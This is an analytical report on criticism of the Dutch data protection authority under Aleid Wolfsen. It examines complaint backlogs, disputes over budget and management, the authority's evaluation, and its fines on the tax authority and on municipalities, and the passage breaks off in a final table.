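# Criticism of the Dutch data protection authority under Aleid Wolfsen, 2016–2026

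## What the AP does and how a complaint becomes a sanction

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) is the independent Dutch data protection authority. It supervises how companies, government agencies and other organisations use personal data, and enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that has applied since 25 May 2018. Aleid Wolfsen, a former mayor of Utrecht, chaired the AP from August 2016 to 31 July 2026. During those ten years, critics repeatedly said that the AP kept complainants waiting too long, that its sanctions did not match the harm done, and that it lacked the means to supervise artificial intelligence. The criticism about sanctions centred on the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters.

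Most of this criticism concerns the organisation and some concerns Wolfsen personally, a distinction that matters because the chair does not decide alone. The AP is run by a board of three, made up of the chair and two other members, and fines and other major decisions go through this board. The board regulations of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) also provide for extraordinary members. Geert Potjewijd, a corporate lawyer, succeeded Wolfsen on 1 August 2026. DutchNews's *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP* (2026) reports that he spent decades defending companies such as Meta and TikTok against privacy claims.

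Besides handling complaints, the AP receives between about 21,000 and 27,000 data-breach notifications a year, advises on draft laws, approves codes of conduct and works on cross-border cases with its European counterparts. *Evaluatie Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (Zouridis, Leenes and colleagues, 2024), a study by Tilburg University and the consultancy Berenschot, describes these tasks in detail. It covers 2018–2023 and is the main source for how the AP works internally.

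### Complaints and tips

Anyone who believes that an organisation has misused their personal data may complain to the AP under Article 77 of the GDPR. The AP must handle the complaint "to the extent appropriate" and tell the complainant about its progress and outcome. A report of a possible violation that does not concern the sender's own data is called a tip. For example, a customer can file a complaint that a shop has kept a copy of her passport, while a shop employee who reports the same practice is sending a tip.

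Some tips lead the AP to investigate, but it has no duty to act on them. In 2023 it reviewed all the untreated tips from 2022 and earlier, took up the ones it judged serious and closed the rest for lack of capacity. It could not close complaints this way. However, the AP's yearly total of "complaints" also includes written tips and registered telephone tips. Of the 12,307 it counted in 2023, only 3,783 were complaints in the legal sense.

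How much work the duty requires is open to argument, since "to the extent appropriate" plainly does not mean a full investigation every time. Zouridis and colleagues report that the AP believes it must handle every complaint that contains signs of a violation and therefore sets no priorities among them, which makes it hard to work efficiently. This is somewhat at odds with the AP's published criteria for deciding which complaints to investigate further. In practice the AP does choose among complaints, but only at a later stage, when it decides how thoroughly to treat each one.

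### From the front desk to the courts

Complaints from the public go to the AP's front desk, the Informatie- en Meldpunt Privacy. Staff there check whether the complainant has supplied enough evidence and, if not, ask for more. If the file shows a violation, the AP takes the action it considers suitable. If the file contains too little to suggest one, the AP closes it and explains why.

For everything in between, the AP decides whether to investigate further. It considers whether the violation is continuing, whether it points to a wider problem in society, whether a court or another body is already dealing with it, and whether the AP has investigated the subject before. It also considers whether the matter is really about the GDPR, since a rent dispute with a privacy angle belongs with the rent tribunal. An organisation that has already stopped voluntarily usually gets a letter at most. When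 the AP decides against further investigation, it phones the complainant to discuss other solutions, such as neighbourhood mediation or a legal advice desk. Sometimes it raises the problem with the organisation itself.

On its website, the AP promises to tell complainants the outcome or progress of their complaint after three months. Its internal instructions for staff mention only "a reasonable time", and interviews for the evaluation confirmed that the AP did not always meet its deadlines.

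More complicated complaints move up to first-line investigation. When selecting them, the AP looks for complaints that come from a law firm or interest group, concern an organisation that has offended before, involve a subject that is sensitive in the media, or look likely to lead to a formal measure. First-line investigators can settle the matter informally, issue a reprimand themselves, or write a report and pass it to the enforcement department. If a cross-border complaint concerns a company with its EU headquarters in another member state, the authority there almost always leads the case, and the AP can comment or object but cannot decide it alone.

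A small number of cases become full investigations. The head of the investigations department and the responsible director decide to open one after putting the proposal to the board. The trigger can be a complaint, a tip, a data breach or a request from the board after politicians or the press raise an issue. A team draws up a plan, notifies the organisation, gathers information, on site if necessary, and sets out the facts and its legal assessment in a report. On average this takes at least a year. The interviews also suggested that the AP still often chose what to investigate ad hoc, which it hoped to remedy with a new supervision strategy.

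The legal department then reviews the report and advises the board on whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the AP should enforce, and with which instrument. The board makes the decision. The organisation can object, in which case a separate department reconsiders the decision and submits a draft ruling to the board. After that the organisation can go to court, which can overturn the decision. VoetbalTV, for instance, never had to pay its fine because the Council of State found that the AP had not weighed all the interests the company had put forward. Complainants can object too, and since 2023 the AP has closed every complaint with a formal decision that explains how.

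One case from Voorschoten, a municipality near Leiden, followed most of this route. It began with a complaint about the data the municipality held on individual households' waste. According to a document of the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the AP investigated extensively and published a fine on 16 November 2023. The municipality had kept the data longer than necessary and had not informed residents properly. When the document was written, the municipality had corrected both faults and the period for objections was still running.

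Few complaints lead to a sanction, and the AP never intended that most should. Its policy rules on complaints (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2018) made compliance the first aim, so a telephone call can settle a complaint if it is enough to make the organisation follow the rules. According to *Privacywaakhond grote toename van privacyklachten*, a trade-press report in Security Management, in a third of complaints the AP explained the rules in a conversation or helped the parties to a solution.

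The formal measures are heavier:

- A reprimand establishes that an organisation broke the law, without a financial penalty.
- An order under periodic penalty requires the organisation to end a continuing violation, and to pay a set sum if it does not.
- A processing ban stops the use of the data altogether.
- A fine can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AP can fine public bodies as well as companies.

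In 2023 the AP finished handling 3,515 complaints. It also carried out 677 lighter interventions, such as letters and conversations, and recorded eight fines and eight other corrective measures. Not all of those sanctions began with a complaint, so comparing these figures overstates the chance that a complaint leads to a sanction.

### Independence

No minister may tell the AP which cases to take up or how to decide them. The GDPR requires this because government bodies are among the largest users of personal data that the AP supervises. Dutch law therefore exempts the AP from several of the rules for independent administrative bodies, including those that allow a minister to set policy rules for them or annul their decisions. The AP does not answer to the government for its decisions, but organisations can challenge them in court.

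The government appoints the AP's chair for a five-year term, renewable once, and funds the authority. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), a letter to parliament from the state secretary for justice, the ministry pays a lump sum of about €49 million a year from 2025, and the AP alone decides how to divide it among its tasks. The ministry therefore has no say in individual cases but has a great deal of influence over how many the AP can handle, which is central to much of the later argument about complaints.

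### A broader mission and a sterner style

The AP rewrote its mission twice under Wolfsen. In 2017 its mission was to promote and guard citizens' right to careful handling of their personal data. For most of 2018–2023 it described itself as the independent supervisor that "promotes and guards the protection of personal data". In April 2024 it adopted a new version, labelled a working title, in which it "protects people in a digital world". It used nearly the same words in the foreword to its annual report for 2024, with "citizens" instead of "people".

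Zouridis and colleagues regard this as a real change, from the means (protecting data) to the end (protecting people). They conclude that the AP stayed within the law but went close to its limits, and that it made a large promise it would have to keep. In their view, the old wording gave staff and outsiders a clearer idea of what the AP was for. The formal change came after the period they evaluated, but they see the same broadening earlier, for example in 2023, when the AP began coordinating algorithm supervision. Some of their interviewees wanted an authority that looked beyond the GDPR, while others would have preferred one that did fewer things and did them well.

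In 2018 the AP concentrated on explaining the new law and carried out few investigations and imposed few fines. It announced in an early report on complaints that these would more often lead to investigations and sanctions, and from 2019 its emphasis moved from promoting compliance to enforcing it. The evaluators describe this as a move from the role of a pragmatic consultant towards that of a judge. The change shows much more in the AP's tone and its use of fines than in how often it investigated. It imposed one fine in 2018, 13 in 2022 and eight in 2023, while the number of completed investigations fell from 70 in 2019 to 16 in 2023. The AP says it had replaced many short inquiries into minor violations with fewer, longer ones. It opened 11 new investigations in 2023.

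Opinion on the sterner style was split, sometimes within the same group of interviewees. Many data protection officers, the internal privacy supervisors that many organisations must appoint, were surprised by it or dissatisfied with it and wanted more practical help. Yet most respondents also thought the AP could be tougher and impose more fines.

Several respondents referred to the chair's firm public statements, and some thought the AP's authority suffered when he commented on matters outside the scope of the GDPR or spoke too categorically about new developments. The evaluation treats this as a trade-off, since an authority needs an outspoken chair if it wants to explore new ground but a restrained one if it wants to be 98% certain.

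The dispute over "legitimate interest", a ground on which organisations may use data without consent, shows how easily Wolfsen and the AP are treated as one. Meijer and Brand (2026), in *New chair of the Netherlands’ DPA*, attribute an "ultra-strict" reading of this ground to Wolfsen, while the evaluation attributes the strict reading to the AP. The critics had a point on the substance, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that a purely commercial interest can qualify as legitimate.

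### The 2024 evaluation and who should have ordered it

This report cites the evaluation often, but the evaluation has limits. The AP's own board initiated it and appointed an outside steering committee under the sociologist Paul Schnabel. The committee engaged the researchers, who finished their report on 31 October 2024. Parliament received it, together with the committee's recommendations, on 3 March 2025.

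The researchers used a model by the Harvard scholar Mark Moore, in which a public body creates value when its mission, its capacity and the expectations of the people around it match. They studied laws, annual reports and confidential internal documents, and held about thirty interviews, some of them with groups. Outside the AP they spoke to regulators, lawyers, academics, company representatives, privacy organisations and the national ombudsman. Nobody is listed as a complainant, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what waiting for the AP was like, even if the ombudsman and the privacy organisations could speak for some of those who waited. The researchers also asked the AP to check and approve their account of several internal procedures, so it is a reliable guide to how the AP describes its work but a weaker one to what happens when things go wrong.

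The study did not cover police data, the EU's newer digital laws or the supervision of AI, because it lacked the research time and budget. Its remarks on the AP's role in AI are therefore mostly interviewees' opinions.

The largest limitation is that the AP counted complaints handled, investigations completed and fines imposed, but could not establish whether any of this led organisations to treat personal data better. So Zouridis and colleagues could not determine whether the AP was doing well, or better than before. They also did not quantitatively analyse its efficiency. Their finding that its capacity lagged behind its ambitions rests on documents, output figures and interviews.

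Dutch law requires an evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of every independent administrative body every five years. The justice ministry held from the start that it should commission the AP's evaluation, as ministries normally do. The AP appealed to its far-reaching independence under European law, and the disagreement delayed the evaluation. In July 2025 the ministry repeated its position. It argued that a minister answers politically for the system as a whole, that the GDPR permits financial control of a data protection authority, and that ministries already commission the evaluations of other regulators whose independence rests on European law, such as the central bank.

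The ministry's best argument is the comparison with other regulators. Its argument from the GDPR is weaker, because the provision concerns an authority's spending, while a study of effectiveness soon extends to how the authority chooses its cases. The AP's position also has an evident weakness, since a body that orders its own evaluation helps set the questions. Schnabel's committee took no side and advised the ministry and the AP to agree beforehand next time.

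The state secretary concluded that the evaluation did not give the insight into efficiency and effectiveness that the law requires. He attributed this mainly to the missing measurements, not to the researchers' work. The AP has since agreed to develop indicators in consultation with the ministry, which also wants to use them to judge whether the AP's budget is adequate.

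## Complaint backlogs and the dispute over their cause

The AP acknowledges in its annual reports that complaints wait longer than they should, and it blames a shortage of staff. Its critics agree that the waits are too long, but many reject this explanation and argue that the AP managed itself badly or spent its fast-growing budget on other things.

### What the figures count

The table uses figures from Zouridis and colleagues. The second column counts both tips and complaints, while the third and fourth count only complaints in the legal sense.

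| Year | Complaints and tips received | Complaints received | Complaints closed | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27,854 | 9,167 | 4,889 | no figure |
| 2020 | 25,590 | 4,720 | 5,861 | 1,500 complaints and 8,300 tips |
| 2021 | 18,914 | 4,720 | 4,355 | more than 10,000 complaints and tips |
| 2022 | 13,113 | 2,962 | no figure | 1,713 complaints |
| 2023 | 12,307 | 3,783 | 3,515 | about 1,650 complaints |

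The backlog column needs the most care because the counting method changes from row to row. The apparent fall from more than 10,000 in 2021 to 1,713 in 2022 is largely due to the exclusion of tips from the later figure. The number 4,720 appears for both 2020 and 2021, which looks like a copying error in one of the two years. The reported backlog also does not match the numbers of complaints received and closed. The AP received 4,278 more complaints than it closed in 2019, and closed 1,141 more than it received in 2020. That should have left more than 3,100 open at the end of 2020, about twice the reported backlog. The AP may have counted only complaints that nobody had started on.

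News reports have generally used the broad count. For instance, DutchNews.nl's *Privacy complaints skyrocket, watchdog says it needs more staff* (2020) reported nearly 28,000 complaints in 2019, of which only about a third were complaints in the legal sense.

The same confusion affects a number that several critics have used. *The Netherlands*, a one-page criticism of the AP by noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna that files complaints with data protection authorities, gives the 2020 backlog as 9,800 complaints. This combines 1,500 complaints with 8,300 tips, so about 85% were reports on which the AP had no duty to act. noyb also calculated that 0.21% of the 72,358 complaints from 2019 to 2021 led to an investigation and 0.03% to a fine, but this total includes tips too. Without them, the percentages are roughly four times as high, at about 0.8% and 0.1%, which still supports noyb's point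 that complaints rarely lead to formal action. Its other objection, that the AP had still not decided complaints noyb filed years earlier, does not depend on the count.

The size of a backlog does not show how long each complainant waits. About 1,650 complaints were waiting in 2023, and the AP closed 3,515 that year, so the backlog amounted to between five and six months of work. An individual would wait that long only if the AP took complaints strictly in order and each one required the same effort. In practice, the effort varies from a phone call to a full investigation. In 2020, the 1,500 waiting complaints amounted to about three months of work at that year's pace, but the AP said on its website that it took six months on average before it could handle a complaint.

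### The figures for 2024 and 2025

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) stated in its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025), that it had handled more than 7,500 complaints in 2024, over twice as many as in 2023. Most of this increase probably reflects how the AP counted complaints. According to the law firm Linklaters' summary of the AP's complaints report for 2025, the AP received 5,077 formal written complaints in 2025, 93% more than in 2024, and 6,052 tips, 65% more. It therefore received only about 2,600 formal complaints in 2024. Even if it had also cleared its whole backlog, it could not have reached 7,500 without counting tips.

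The AP counted more than 13,500 complaints and tips for 2025, up 75%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year*. Linklaters lists complaints and tips that add up to 11,129. The remaining 2,400 or so may be telephone tips, which the AP included in its total in earlier years.

The rise is less dramatic over a longer period. A 75% increase in 2025 implies a total of about 7,700 in 2024, far below the 12,307 of 2023. If the AP counted in the same way throughout, the 2025 total was only about a tenth above that of 2023 and about half that of 2019. Complaints in the legal sense rose more, to a third above their 2023 level. A data breach at Clinical Diagnostics, a laboratory that processed samples for cervical cancer screening, accounted for just over 400 of these complaints.

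If the AP closed complaints at its 2023 pace, a year like 2025 would add more than 1,500 to the backlog. According to Security Management, the AP said that the increase had made it difficult to answer everyone in time and that long waits remained a concern. Some of this work results from how organisations handle requests about personal data. Most complaints and tips concerned organisations that did not disclose what data they held, disclosed it late, or refused to delete it. Wolfsen called it worrying that so many responded badly at first. The AP was preparing to fine organisations directly if they ignored access requests, which might eventually shorten the queue because people would have less reason to complain.

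### How the AP limited its workload

The AP coped partly by cutting its telephone hours to limit the number of complaints coming in. It reduced them from eight hours a day to six in 2020 and to two in 2021. By 2023 the lines were open for eight hours a week. The fall in the broad count from 27,854 to 12,307 is therefore poor evidence that people had fewer privacy problems, since that count includes telephone tips and people had much less time to phone them in.

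In 2023 the AP shortened its queue by closing the less serious old tips without investigating them. This was probably sensible for an authority that could not keep up, but it risked missing important cases that a quick reading would not reveal. The AP itself points out that a single complaint about a possibly discriminatory list can turn out to affect millions of people, as happened with the tax authority.

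Companies also had to wait for the AP. A multinational that wants to send personal data to its branches outside the European Economic Area can adopt binding corporate rules, an internal code that needs official approval. The AP assesses the code, coordinates with its European counterparts and submits it to their joint board. According to the AP's annual reports, approval could take five to seven years because the AP lacked capacity, even though it had assigned more staff to this work in 2018. Zouridis and colleagues found that companies increasingly decided not to apply, so the delay reduced demand here too. In 2021 the AP also took up 18 of 56 requests for help from other European authorities late or not at all.

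### The National Ombudsman's criticism

The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, investigates how Dutch public bodies treat people. His December 2021 report, *Voor een dichte deur* ("At a closed door"), examined what happened when people told the AP they were dissatisfied with how it had handled their privacy complaint. These were complaints about the AP's own service, not the original complaints about a company or government body. Critics often cite the report as a verdict on the backlog, but its subject was narrower.

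Van Zutphen concluded that the AP seemed mainly concerned with keeping such people at a distance, according to Computable, a Dutch IT magazine. People did not know what they could do if they disagreed with a decision. The AP appeared to lose much time on letters that referred them to complicated rules. A practical solution would have helped them and saved the AP work, because dissatisfied people usually keep coming back until someone solves their problem. Van Zutphen accepted that the AP was under pressure, but said its capacity problems "may not be an excuse" for how it treated them.

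This argument is strong on poor communication with complainants, since a small budget can explain why someone waits a year but hardly why nobody tells them how to object. It is weaker as an explanation of the whole backlog. Repeated letters and calls certainly take time, but the Ombudsman's findings include no estimate of how much.

Wolfsen replied in May 2022 that the AP was working hard to improve its internal processes. In a further letter, which noyb dates to 12 July 2022, Van Zutphen wrote that these intentions contrasted sharply with practice. Computable, in an article openly hostile to Wolfsen, reported that people who had complained about the AP's service in August 2021 were still waiting in 2022.

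The AP began issuing formal decisions on complaints in 2023 in response to the Ombudsman's recommendations, and its staff now contact complainants more often. It also hired outside staff to finish the complaints left over from 2022, but the backlog grew again within the year. The new procedure does more to improve how complainants are treated than to shorten their wait, and it may have added to the AP's workload. Linklaters reports 83 new appeal cases in 2025, 73% more than in 2023.

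### The argument for more money

In *Een sterke digitale rechtsstaat*, a position paper of November 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) admitted that it did not meet even the most basic requirement of European law for complaints, which is to investigate them promptly and carefully. It attributed this to a lack of money.

The AP had support from parliament, whose inquiry into fraud policy and public services had recommended a budget of at least €100 million a year. The AP proposed to reach that amount in steps, from €45.2 million in 2024 to €64 million in 2025, €94 million in 2027 and €100 million in 2028. The government's budget provided about €49 million a year instead. The AP added that the increases already promised were for new tasks and did not help with existing ones.

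In May 2025 the Socialist Party MP Van Nispen asked the government to take at least a first step towards a larger budget in 2026 (*Motie van het lid Van Nispen*, 2025). The motion referred to the inquiry's recommendation but did not specify an amount. Two months later the structural budget was unchanged, and the state secretary wanted better evidence before deciding how large it should be. Substantial increases had followed an earlier motion, which the House of Representatives adopted in February 2021.

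The AP often compared itself with other Dutch regulators. In a reply quoted by Computable, it said it had 184 full-time posts in 2020, while the financial markets authority had 600 and the consumer and markets authority 641. This comparison is a weak guide to what the AP needs, because the regulators have different duties. The AP had a high budget compared with other European data protection authorities, but it also received more complaints and data-breach notifications than most.

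The most detailed attempt to calculate the AP's needs was KPMG's *Onderzoek taken en financiële middelen bij AP* (2020), a study that the justice ministry and the AP commissioned together. In its annual report for 2020, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that independent research had shown that it needed to grow from 184 posts to 470. That goes further than KPMG did. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020), which summarises the study for parliament, KPMG's estimates were:

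- 173 to 275 posts for the most urgent work, at €19.4 million to €37.9 million a year
- 275 to 326 posts if the AP also did more on its own initiative, such as exploratory investigations, at €33 million to €45 million a year

KPMG listed another 144 posts separately, as a risk, in case the volume of complaints, notifications and similar work kept growing. It left them out of its estimates because the extent of this growth was uncertain and the available data could not show that the posts were necessary. The AP's figure of 470 posts is KPMG's highest estimate plus these 144.

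By 2024 the AP had 313 posts, near the top of KPMG's range, and still could not handle complaints as the law requires. This is evidence that money was not the only problem, but it does not refute the AP's case, because KPMG had to rely on the AP's own projections and the AP had meanwhile taken on new work, including coordinating algorithm supervision.

### The argument about management

Criticism of Wolfsen's management predates the GDPR backlog. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, *Leegloop bij AP bedreigt toezicht op privacywet* (Leupen and Piersma, 2018), an article in the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reported that experienced staff were leaving and that the board was divided. Insiders blamed Wolfsen's authoritarian style. They said he often clashed with his fellow board member, used his casting vote to get his way and did not ask his own experts for information. They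 also complained about a new layer of four directors between the board and the specialists, three of whom came from outside the AP and had no background in privacy law.

The AP replied the same day in a companion article, *Privacywaakhond mist tanden op moment suprême* (Leupen and Piersma, 2018). It acknowledged discussions within the board but said the board had never formally voted. It attributed the departures to reorganisation and a tight labour market, and pointed out that it had grown from 72 posts to 123 and had hired many experienced people. Four days later the minister responsible, Sander Dekker, told parliament that 11 people had left since May 2017 and 54 had joined, and that he did not recognise the picture of an exodus (Tweede Kamer, *Vragenuur*, 2018).

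Dekker's numbers are evidence against the claim that the AP was emptying, but not against the claim that it was losing its best people. The later evaluation partly supports the insiders' account, because it describes staff turnover as relatively high and respondents found that AP staff varied in experience. The 2018 articles are evidence about Wolfsen's style in his first two years, but they cannot show that it caused a backlog that formed afterwards.

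KPMG found that the AP was still being built up as an organisation, with little automation and several management functions missing or barely developed. The AP had no cost model and had only just begun to record how its staff spent their time, so it could not reliably tell how much work a complaint took. KPMG expected that the AP could become more efficient through experience, better procedures and investment in systems such as case tracking. Dekker added that the AP had greatly exceeded its budget in recent years despite structural increases.

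These findings also give the AP a partial defence. It had grown from 103 posts at the end of 2017 to 184 in 2020, and some disorder is normal at that speed. Dekker conceded that the AP could not fund the necessary investment in its operations itself, and gave it a one-off €3.5 million for this and other temporary problems. Bad management is hard to separate from lack of money when the missing systems cost money. Zouridis and colleagues found that the AP later became much better at sorting complaints for first-line investigation.

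According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025), Dral, an MP for the centre-right liberal VVD, criticised the AP in March 2025. She said that its budget had grown "exponentially" for years, while it regularly defended untenable legal positions that led to long and expensive court cases. Her main example was the dispute with the tennis association KNLTB over legitimate interest. She also objected to the AP's slow response to the organisation Offlimits, which had asked it in early October 2024 to act against a deepfake pornography website. Three months later, the AP confirmed that it was considering how best to use its time and resources on the problem. It hoped to tell Offlimits within another three months what this meant for the request.

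The deepfake case is a good example of delay in a serious matter, but it does not show whether poor priorities or understaffing caused it. The lost court cases are relevant only if they took up much of the AP's capacity, and Dral gave no figure for that. Kathmann, an MP for GroenLinks-PvdA, replied that parliament should also examine its own role, because clearer laws for particular sectors would give the AP better direction.

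### Budget, staff and output

The AP's budget grew from €7.9 million in 2016 to about €49 million in 2025, not adjusted for inflation. Figures from Zouridis and colleagues allow part of this growth to be compared with the number of complaints closed.

| | 2019 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's contribution | €20.5 million | €36.4 million | +77% |
| All posts | 170 | 259 | +52% |
| Posts in customer contact and investigations | 50 | 58 | +17% |
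| Posts in policy, international work, strategy and communications | 29 | 57 | +98% |
| Posts in internal operations | 24 | 47 | +98% |
| Complaints closed | 4,889 | 3,515 | −28% |

The AP closed fewer complaints despite having far more money, but only about 8 of its 89 extra posts went to the department that handles complaints from the public and carries out investigations. In 2021 that department shrank from 58 posts to 48, and the number of complaints closed fell by a quarter. So the AP has a point that more money did not mean much more capacity for complaints. Its critics can answer that the AP itself divides its lump sum among its tasks, and that it chose to broaden its mission while people were waiting. Some of the growth was hard to avoid, though, such as the strengthening of internal operations that KPMG had recommended.

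The number of complaints closed is also a crude measure. The changes of 2023 may well have made the work slower but better, and the available figures do not show whether the slower pace reflects this or inefficiency.

For this reason, the state secretary at the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid concluded in July 2025 that, without measures of efficiency and effect, nobody could tell whether the AP needed more money or could do more with what it had. Besides the agreed indicators, he wanted the AP to report how much of its budget went to work it could not refuse, such as complaints, and how much to work it chose itself. He also proposed multiplying the average cost of each type of work by its expected volume, to calculate how much more money a rise in complaints would require. KPMG had recommended much the same in November 2020. Dekker and the AP had both endorsed its recommendations,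 and Dekker wanted to carry them out by the end of 2023.

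## Whether the fines matched the harm

Most victims of the childcare benefits scandal did not know that the tax authority was using their nationality against them, so they never complained to the AP. The AP fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022. Critics object that it acted too late, that the fines were far too small for the harm, and that fining the state is pointless. They often make these objections together, but each needs different evidence.

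### One woman's suspicion

From 2013 the tax authority used an algorithm, the risk classification model, to select benefit applications for extra checks. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch, although this has no bearing on the right to childcare benefit. Officials also took second nationality into account when assessing reports of fraud. In sworn evidence to the parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services, Wolfsen described how the AP found out (transcript in Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023).

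In 2017 a woman told the AP that she suspected her second nationality was attracting the tax authority's attention, but that she could not prove it. The AP at first answered that nothing was wrong. The tax authority claimed that it did not hold data on second nationalities, though Wolfsen could not remember whether it said so before or after the AP's answer. An experienced employee then told him that the woman was dissatisfied and that the case did not feel right. By that time the National Ombudsman had also investigated. Wolfsen agreed to an investigation, which began in 2018 and which he said would never have happened without this woman.

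The investigation started slowly because the tax authority cooperated poorly. When the AP's investigators searched the systems themselves, they found the second nationalities of about 1.4 million people. Municipalities had passed these on until 2014, and nobody had deleted them. The AP published its findings in 2020 and imposed the first fine in 2021, four years after the woman's report.

The second case began in February 2020, when the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL revealed the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a system in which the tax authority recorded signs of possible fraud. The AP published its findings in October 2021 and imposed the fine in April 2022.

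Wolfsen deserves some credit for reopening a case that his organisation had dismissed, though this is his own account. The AP also has a reasonable excuse for part of the delay, because the tax authority gave it false information and it may have had too few staff to check the denial sooner, with only about 75 posts when Wolfsen started. But the staff shortage does not explain why the AP gave the woman such a definite answer.

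The AP's failure to discover FSV is harder to excuse. It was already investigating the tax authority while thousands of officials there had access to the system (more than 5,000 in February 2020), yet it learned of FSV from journalists. In 2023, Wolfsen also read in the news that the tax authority still had another risk model, RAM, which it was supposed to have switched off in 2018.

Complaints were unlikely to reveal these systems. From 2017 to October 2023, the AP received fewer than 200 complaints about the tax authority, municipalities and the main social security bodies combined, 47 of them about the tax authority. Wolfsen explained that people did not know what was happening to their data, so the AP had to investigate on its own initiative. Asked whether it had been able to do enough of this, he answered "utterly insufficient". He also said that the AP could have halted SyRI, a government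 system for detecting welfare fraud that a court later declared unlawful, but that it lacked the staff.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) noted in its annual report for 2024 that the inquiry had found the AP's budget inadequate. This finding supports Wolfsen's explanation for the lack of own-initiative work, but it does less to answer the criticism that the AP mishandled the one good lead it had.

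### How the AP arrived at the amounts

The €2.75 million fine covered three violations: the tax authority held second nationalities it did not need, used nationality in the risk model, and used it again to look for organised fraud. The annual report of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), *Jaarverslag 2021*, calls this processing unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper. Wolfsen told the inquiry that the AP had some trouble choosing a legal standard and borrowed "improper" from the Ombudsman. He said he would now rely directly on the ban on discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and reach the same outcome.

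The fine for FSV was the AP's highest until then. It consisted of six parts:

- €1 million because the tax authority had no legal basis for the system
- €750,000 because it had not defined the system's purpose beforehand
- €750,000 because the information was inaccurate or out of date
- €500,000 for poor security
- €450,000 because it waited more than a year before asking its internal data protection officer for advice
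- €250,000 for keeping the data too long

The tax authority's fine for requesting advice late was almost half its fine for having no legal basis. The total depends mainly on which rules the tax authority broke. What happened to the people in the system affects the total less directly, as a reason to raise or lower the fine for each violation.

Both practices began well before the GDPR applied. The AP found that FSV had violated the core principles of the GDPR and of the law before it, but the earlier law gave the AP little power to fine. Until 2016, the AP could do little more than impose an order under periodic penalty. From 2016 to May 2018, it could fine only for intent or gross negligence, and it had to give a warning first. The fines could therefore reflect very little of what the tax authority had done before May 2018, although it had been using the risk model since 2013.

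According to Wolfsen, FSV held roughly half a million signals on 244,273 people and more than 85,000 companies and other legal entities. The FSV fine comes to about €15 per person. The first fine comes to about €2 for each of the 1.4 million people whose second nationality the tax authority held, although many of them had never applied for a benefit.

These ratios show how little the tax authority paid per record, but they are a poor measure of whether the fine fitted the harm, because the harm varied enormously. Some people listed in FSV probably never noticed. But officials consulted it when someone asked for a payment plan or debt relief, and being listed could be a reason to refuse. It included more than 7,000 parents whom the state later compensated as victims of the benefits scandal. The ratios also do not show what victims received, because a fine punishes the offender and compensates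 no one.

Nobody could have calculated the harm precisely, because officials could export FSV data to spreadsheets and share them with other public bodies, and the tax authority did not log who did so. Wolfsen told the inquiry that it was impossible to trace where the data had gone or what the consequences had been. The tax authority avoided a fine based on measured harm because it had kept poor records.

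It is still fair to call the fines low, since both were below a fifth of the €20 million maximum and Wolfsen himself called the cases "very serious". But a higher fine would have helped the parents only if it had made the tax authority change sooner or deterred others.

### What a fine on the state achieves

A fine on a ministry mostly moves public money from one part of the state to another. No shareholders lose money, and citizens cannot switch to a different tax authority. Wolfsen argued for fines on the grounds that a prohibition without a penalty does not deter. He told the inquiry that if car theft were unlawful but not punishable, thieves would only ever have to give the car back. He thought organisations became much more aware of privacy law once violations could cost them money.

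This is plausible in general, but the fines did not stop either practice at the tax authority. By Wolfsen's account, the tax authority's resistance ended when a new state secretary, Alexandra van Huffelen, took office, well before the first fine. The tax authority also shut FSV down soon after the press revealed it, two years before the second fine. Publicity and political pressure seem to have influenced the tax authority more than the fines did.

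The fines did not fix the tax authority's privacy problems either. In April 2024 the AP decided to supervise it more intensively, and in December it urged the tax authority to strengthen its privacy organisation, the staff who are supposed to make the rest of the tax authority follow the law. The AP's *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), a letter of 24 March based partly on interviews with 32 people, reports clear improvements. Senior management had set out who was responsible for what, and staff worked together much better. But legal questions still piled up, employees did not know who settled disagreements about the GDPR, and the tax authority had no central list of what it still had to do to comply.

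No one can say how much worse this would have been without the fines, or whether they deterred other public bodies. Close supervision at least produced changes that the AP could point to, as did its investigation of DUO, the agency that pays student grants. The AP found DUO's fraud algorithm discriminatory in 2024. The education minister had already taken steps to compensate students and change the system, partly because of the AP's interim report.

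### Files on Muslims

The AP's later decisions about government research into Muslim communities make it harder to find a consistent policy. In September 2023 the social affairs minister told parliament that her ministry had carried out such research without a legal basis. The AP then opened an investigation and set out the results in *Onderzoek AP* (2025), a letter of 11 April. Outside experts had written at least 12 reports for the ministry between 2016 and 2019, often about imams, preachers or Islamic organisations. The experts examined 31 people without their knowledge and named another 207 in connection with them. Ministry officials also collected information and discussed individuals with other ministries and municipalities.

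The AP concluded that the ministry had unlawfully processed sensitive data about several hundred people, and that this was discriminatory because most of them had an Islamic background. It could not determine the exact number because the ministry's records were too fragmented. Yet the AP imposed no sanction, because the minister had admitted the violation and apologised, and the ministry had informed the people it could reach and offered them access to their files. It asked the ministry to destroy the data two months later.

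Ten months after this letter, the AP fined ten municipalities over similar research. The AP's *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete* (2026) contains the decisions on Delft and Ede, which had both hired a research bureau to map their Islamic communities. The resulting files described people's religious beliefs and family ties. Delft and Ede also admitted the violations, but here the AP considered them serious enough to require a fine. It fined each municipality €25,000, less than the amounts in its own fining rules.

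| Case | Fine | People recorded | Fine per person |
|---|---|---|---|
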